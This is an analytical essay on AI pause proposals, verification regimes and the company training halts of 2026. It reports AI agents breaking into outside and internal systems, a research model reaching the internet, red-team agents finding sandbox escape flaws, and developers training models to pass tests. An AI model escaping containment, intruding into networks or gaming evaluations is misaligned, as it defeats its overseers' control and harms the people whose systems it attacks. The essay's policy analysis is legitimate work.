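The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, also wants an international halt, and bases its case mainly on doubts that early signs are reliable. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that developers train AI systems without understanding the goals that result, and that humanity would get only one attempt at controlling a system much more intelligent than itself. They say engineers can study and correct the failures of weaker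 systems, but a failure to control the more intelligent system would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

The argument that monitoring cannot replace a halt, however good it becomes, depends on a sharp difference between the strongest system people can safely study and the first one they cannot control. If the difference is small, lessons from weaker models will mostly apply to stronger ones.

### The case for deliberate pacing

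More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. The letter requests American support for an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstated this request by reporting that the employees had urged the US government to slow AI development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that people could sign the letter even if they did not yet see enough evidence to slow down.

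One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. His position is compatible with waiting for a warning, and planning ahead addresses the shortage of time because governments with the tools ready can respond faster.

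Amodei went further in September and proposed slowing down now. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so studying them would have taught researchers little about these dangers. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

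He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. He would start with evaluators inside each company, then seek agreement among companies in democratic countries, and finally with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Gold reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in July that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" against new capabilities.

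Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for restraint. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown that applies to everyone, since it may keep its lead. That incentive is a good argument for letting someone else set the pace, though it does not make Amodei's reasons wrong.

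### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient. Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, sets out the downsides of government measures such as restricting which models companies may release, and proposes ways to improve resilience without such powers.

*AI as Normal Technology* lists monitoring as one of several means of control, along with audits, fail-safes and "least privilege" (giving a system only the permissions its task requires). The organisation that runs an agent would monitor it and stop it if necessary, without needing an international body to call a general halt. The essay also opposes keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

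Resilience is especially useful when warnings fail. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records and rehearses working on paper can survive an attack even if nobody predicted whether it would come from a criminal, an escaped agent or a model that no monitor has heard of.

But those preparations need funding, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest. On catastrophic risks, Narayanan says in his slides that "we have work to do but we're on track". The incidents of 2026 give that claim mixed support, since Hugging Face detected its intruders within days and the operators of Australia's Medicare portal did not. Resilience works much better against harms that a society can survive and learn from than against the single irreversible failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

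### Opponents of a general slowdown

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance. Each side apparently expected a slowdown to benefit the other.

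The Trump administration objects to a general limit on American companies, but it has delayed particular models when it considered them dangerous. For example, it told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September 2026 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. He cited Meta's decision to delay one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Under this approach, each company monitors itself and waits for a warning before slowing down. It works if companies find the dangers in their models and accept delays, but OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue in June after an alert.

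Yann LeCun disputes the chance of severe harm. He has called large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, Alliancy reported in September. If he is right, fears of losing control of these systems are premature and a pause would achieve little. His argument is less reassuring about hacking, because an agent can break into a hospital's network without human-level general intelligence.

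American voters may slow development for other reasons. *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don't grieve just yet*, a November 2026 opinion column in The Indian Express, says that governors and governors-elect in nine states have imposed or promised pauses on new data centres, stalling 41 per cent of those planned in the United States. It links the voter backlash partly to electricity bills. Such pauses would limit computing power without requiring anyone to check whether a model was safe.

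### What a pause would cost

The most obvious drawback of a pause is the loss of benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a two-year pause delayed a treatment that would save 50,000 lives a year, 100,000 more people would die.

PauseAI replies that its proposal would spare most specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans. That would preserve many of AI's benefits. AlphaFold, one of the UN panel's main examples of those benefits, is a specialised system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. A pause would still delay any discoveries that depend on more capable general models.

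A pause could also come too early. PauseAI accepts that the world would then lose benefits before the risks justified the loss. Researchers might have little to study, as Amodei says was the case in 2023. PauseAI would allow some approved training runs so that safety research could continue, but this requires a way to judge beforehand which runs are safe.

Ending a pause could be dangerous too, because chips would keep improving in the meantime. If governments lifted the limits all at once, developers could suddenly train much stronger models. PauseAI cites a past trend in which the computing power available for a given price doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in ten years but only about 1.7-fold in two, so this is mainly an argument against long pauses. PauseAI would also restrict relevant hardware improvements. Another danger is that a pause never ends. According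 to PauseAI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that AI development could eventually become taboo. To address this, PauseAI proposes stating the conditions for resuming in advance.

The largest drawback of a pause may be that rivals continue. If one country stops alone, it gives up all the benefits of continuing but removes only part of the danger, and a less careful country may take the lead. PauseAI therefore wants a treaty enforced by sanctions and, in extreme cases, military action, which could start a war. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. It suggests that the United States could begin with domestic rules and then try to extend them internationally.

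In the invented example, suppose American companies are responsible for three quarters of the danger and only they would pause, whether now or after a warning. The expected loss from an immediate pause rises to 4.25 units and the expected loss from waiting rises to 3.8, so waiting becomes the better choice. With the other inputs unchanged, an immediate pause is better only if it removes at least 90 per cent of the danger. A pause that includes China could remove that much if each country could check that the other had stopped.

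## Monitoring as part of a slowdown

A pause also depends on monitoring, because monitors have to check that rival countries have stopped. A slower pace helps monitors by giving them more lead time.

In the earlier hospital example, the alarm had to go off at 39 per cent of the dangerous level, because the response took 165 days and AI abilities doubled every four months. If a slowdown stretched the doubling time to eight months, the alarm could go off at 63 per cent. If the dangerous level were a time horizon of 40 hours, testers could wait until models reached 25 hours instead of 16, and would have better evidence. The slowdown would help only against models that don't exist yet, and would give a hospital no extra time against a model that criminals can already use.

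According to Fortune (2026), the employees who signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* wanted tools that could confirm a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

### Pauses that begin with a failed test

Under a conditional pause, developers agree beforehand which result will make them stop. *Coordinated Pausing*, which two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote in 2023, sets out such a scheme:

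1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also halts work on similar models and restricts access to any already in use.
3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models and hold back related research.
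4. The first developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

Such a scheme should shorten the decision stage of the warning chain, since nobody has to debate whether to stop. But its designers leave the most important definitions open: how dangerous a result must be to trigger a halt, and which models count as "similar". Without the second definition, a company that received a notice could not tell whether it applied to its own work.

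Enforcement depends on who runs the scheme. Developers could respond to public pressure, sign a contract with each other, or give one auditor the right to call a halt for all of them. The paper describes this last option as the best compromise between what is desirable and what is achievable. The paper's long-term goal is a legal requirement, with a regulator deciding when work may resume.

A contract may not be enough, because courts find it easier to award damages than to force a company to stop. Suppose a 60-day pause would cost a developer $20 million a day, or $1.2 billion in total. If the penalty for carrying on is $500 million, breaking the contract is cheaper than keeping it. The paper suggests tying penalties to revenue.

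Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel, even if their purpose is safety. An auditor might avoid the problem by notifying each company separately, but the paper leaves that question to specialist lawyers.

The tests can also give misleading results. Once a pause depends on a test, developers have a reason to train models to pass it, so auditors would need to keep some questions private. They would also need to confirm that the model on sale is the one they examined. The released version of OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, differed from the one outsiders had tested. Developers may resist giving auditors that much access because it could expose trade secrets.

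### The company pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei has since written that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have the lead that a pause requires. If every developer adopted the same policy, at most one would have to stop.

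Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless halted some of their work later that year. Several of the halts affected reinforcement learning (RL).

| Company and start | What prompted it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The Hugging Face break-in, and the discovery that agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems | RL training of the latest models meant for release, and other work that ran code or used the internet | Two weeks for the training, longer for some other work |
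| OpenAI, summer | The same events, and signs that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Apparently, its models' break-ins during tests | Outside evaluations of hacking, and riskier RL training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
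| Anthropic, November | No incident, but a stricter standard for the next model | The first stage of that model's training | At least six weeks |

The companies made all these decisions themselves, and no international body is known to have asked for any of the pauses or approved the return to work. National governments had more influence over releases. Fortune reported that American export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks.

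OpenAI began its summer halt on 20 July, when it shut down a service used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company announced the two-week training pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It stressed elsewhere that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". In a post quoted in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

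Early reports linked OpenAI's September training pause to agents' behaviour on US government websites. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* added that the company expected to need more pauses as new problems arose. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI later dated the pause from the configuration error on 20 September and said it had resumed work on 1 October.

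During those 11 days, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training without internet access. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, 22 days later. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

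OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because it wanted more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A week later, neither company had announced a general halt, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Employees said the companies were discussing whether to keep future models in the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones.

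These pauses show that a developer can stop some work within days of an incident, but they were too short for an international monitor to assess what had gone wrong. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in came out on 21 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest training run. If resuming had required an auditor's permission, the auditor could have demanded to see the repairs first.

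One change at OpenAI comes close to a conditional pause. The company now expects on-call staff to stop an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is false, instead of letting it continue as they did in June. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers. An inspector could check whether staff follow the rule by comparing the times of alerts and stoppages.

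Anthropic's November delay was different because it did not follow an incident. The company wanted to improve the new model's alignment and protect it better against theft. It said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continued. In the hospital example, the repairs arrived 45 days late, so a six-week delay would have closed all but three days of the gap, but only if Anthropic's rivals had also waited.

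Both companies now want common limits. Amodei proposes that American law block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved correspondingly. He would also bar companies from using a much more powerful new model to build its successors for about the first 60 to 90 days.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on a capability ceiling until they can monitor their models better. Perplexity could be used to measure capability, but each company calculates it on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its original score. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Pachocki therefore wants several measures and common standards. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for a limit, but according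 to UA.News they did not explain what would happen to a company that broke it.

### What inspectors could check

The most detailed answer comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It deals with projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. To verify a limit on such projects, inspectors would have to answer four questions:

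- Is the computing work that an operator declares what it claims to be?
- Do the declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as a safe test result?
- Does the declared work account for all the computing in known data centres?
- Are there any hidden data centres or large scattered groups of chips?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually answer these questions largely independently of the others.

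| Layer | What inspectors would learn from it | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What work the chips did | Closest view of how chips are used | Unsolved technical problems, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | What data passed between chips | Can be added to existing chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | Can be added to existing chips | Analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
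| Whistleblower programmes | What employees report in confidence | Almost ready to use | Uncertain effectiveness |
| Staff interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | Almost ready to use | Uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | What agencies discover for themselves | A state can act alone | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

The first three layers still need substantial research before states could rely on them. Baker and colleagues also warn that inspections could expose sensitive information or concentrate power. They suggest limiting inspections to very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

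Answering the third question is like auditing a company's accounts. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 100 days of work. That gives 24 million available chip-hours (10,000 chips × 2,400 hours). The operator declares 15 million for training, 7 million for serving customers and 1 million as idle time, and power readings confirm the idle time. That leaves 1 million chip-hours unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the unexplained time is enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

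A gap of that size matters more under a lower limit. It is about a seventh of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but it would exceed a cap of 10²⁴ on its own. Inspectors enforcing the lower cap would therefore need accounts about ten times as precise.

### Inspecting a whole laboratory

Human inspection could start sooner than most of the technical layers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", under which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but could not change anything. They could question employees, examine equipment, and use AI agents to search the records for possible violations.

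This would let inspectors enforce detailed limits. For example, to slow AI that improves AI, they could examine the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether they are meant to make models more capable. They could also check how long agents work without supervision, or whether a data centre is equipped only to run existing models. If an agreement allowed further training for safety, they could test the model before and after to see whether its general abilities had also risen sharply.

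To find undeclared projects, inspectors could compare the chips at declared sites with the production and sales records of the few companies that make nearly all advanced AI chips. They could also check satellite images and electricity use.

AI Frontiers claims that such inspections could verify limits robustly without new technology. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic and its joint review with Redwood at OpenAI lend this some support, because outsiders with good access learned things that were not in published documents. But both companies had agreed to the visits, and nobody has tried the method on a company whose government wanted to conceal something. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of interviews and whistleblowing in such cases as unclear. Whole-lab inspection is probably good enough to begin a slowdown, but its reliability is unproven.

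### An atomic agency for AI

Several people have proposed giving the monitoring to a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need one for superintelligence, with powers to inspect systems and require audits. Under the IAEA's system, states declare their nuclear material, inspectors check it against the states' records, and the agency reports violations to its member states and the UN Security Council.

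AI chips would take the place of uranium in this comparison. They are scarce, hard to make and countable. The IAEA learned in Iraq that inspectors have to look for undeclared nuclear material as well as check what has been declared, and the same would be true of chips. But it is harder to judge whether a chip's use is dangerous than whether uranium's is, because the same chip can train a dangerous model or translate a web page.

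An agency with its own staff could also ease suspicion between rivals. A Chinese company might object less to an inspector employed by an international agency than to one sent by the American government. Neutral inspectors still could not force either government to comply, because the United States and China can each veto Security Council action. If the agency found a violation, the other side's most realistic response might be to stop observing the limit too.

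Amodei wants evaluators inside each company who would do some of the same work by verifying safety practices and reporting incidents, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. He later compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. They could gain experience that an international agency would need, but they would report on domestic companies and could not tell the US government what was happening in Shenzhen.

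### Is a halt easier to verify than a set of rules?

Supporters of a halt often argue that it is simpler to confirm that people have stopped than that they are proceeding safely. The four questions from Baker and colleagues can be used to test this claim.

| Limit | Is declared work genuine? | Do models have the required properties? | Is known computing accounted for? | Are there hidden sites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
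| Close all large AI data centres | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, by checking that machines are off | Yes |
| Stop new training but run existing models | Yes | Only to confirm that they haven't changed | Yes | Yes |
| Cap the computing used for training | Yes, including the size of each run | Not needed for the cap itself | Yes | Yes |
| Continue development under safety rules | Yes | Yes, with tests and safeguards | Yes | Yes |

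Closing the data centres is the easiest limit to check, but few advocates of a halt want to switch off every chatbot and medical tool. If companies keep serving customers, their chips stay in use, and inspectors have to distinguish that work from training. Under PauseAI's exemption for specialised systems, inspectors would also have to decide whether a model that reads medical scans was still specialised.

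Inspectors could enforce a cap on training compute without deciding whether a model was safe. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and let inspectors monitor them. The agreement would also prohibit some AI research, which is much harder to observe than a data centre.

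Safety rules require the most judgement. Inspectors must know which model they are testing and whether it is the one the company released. Even if they verify every test result, they can't be sure that the tests measure the danger. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that verification can't solve.

The claim is therefore mostly right about known sites but not about hidden ones, because inspectors still face all four limits when searching for them. Missing a hidden site could matter even more during a halt than under safety rules, because a secret project could overtake everyone who had stopped. Under safety rules, honest developers would keep advancing, so the project would gain a smaller advantage.

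The partial pauses of 2026 would have been particularly hard to verify. OpenAI stopped some training while it continued smaller runs, and Anthropic delayed one model while other research went on. In either case, an inspector could have learned very little from a power meter outside the building.

### Objections to verification

**Trade secrets and espionage.** Companies do not want rivals to read their code, and governments fear that inspectors will spy. AI Frontiers argues that inspections would reveal little that China or the United States could not already obtain through hacking, bribery or employees who change jobs. Anthropic evidently thinks theft can be prevented, since it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers.

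Baker and colleagues favour technology that would let inspectors confirm a fact about a model without seeing the model. This answers the objection better, but much of the technology is not ready. Governments that want to start now would have to accept more exposure, though they could perhaps limit it by beginning with chip records and power use, which reveal less than code.

**Small hidden projects.** Inspectors can't find every chip in the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would require operators to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors can therefore overlook many small groups without missing a violation of the cap, as long as nobody combines them.

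**Falling computing needs.** A fixed cap weakens as developers find more efficient methods. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then after two years a developer could stay within the cap and train a model that would once have needed eight times as much computing. The 16 chips could then do the original five years of work in a little over seven months.

Governments could lower the cap, but it would then apply to more universities and small companies. They could also restrict research into efficiency, but inspectors would then have to monitor ideas as well as machines. The draft acknowledges that advances in AI methods could make the agreement less effective. A cap is therefore better at gaining a few years than at providing a permanent limit.

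**Lack of political will.** Washington and Beijing both rejected a slowdown in September, and Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible. AI Frontiers expects attitudes to change if AI causes mass unemployment or helps terrorists, since both countries would suffer. It compares this to the late 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union began to let each other's inspectors count nuclear weapons. It suggests that if either country refused inspection, the other could slow its rival through export controls or sabotage. But sabotage could provoke the kind of confrontation an agreement is meant to prevent.

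Baker and colleagues also think a terrorist attack or a near miss could persuade rivals to cooperate quickly. But a government that waits for such an event before it begins developing chip monitors and training inspectors will lose much of the time a slowdown could have provided. Starting this work now would not commit any country to a pause.
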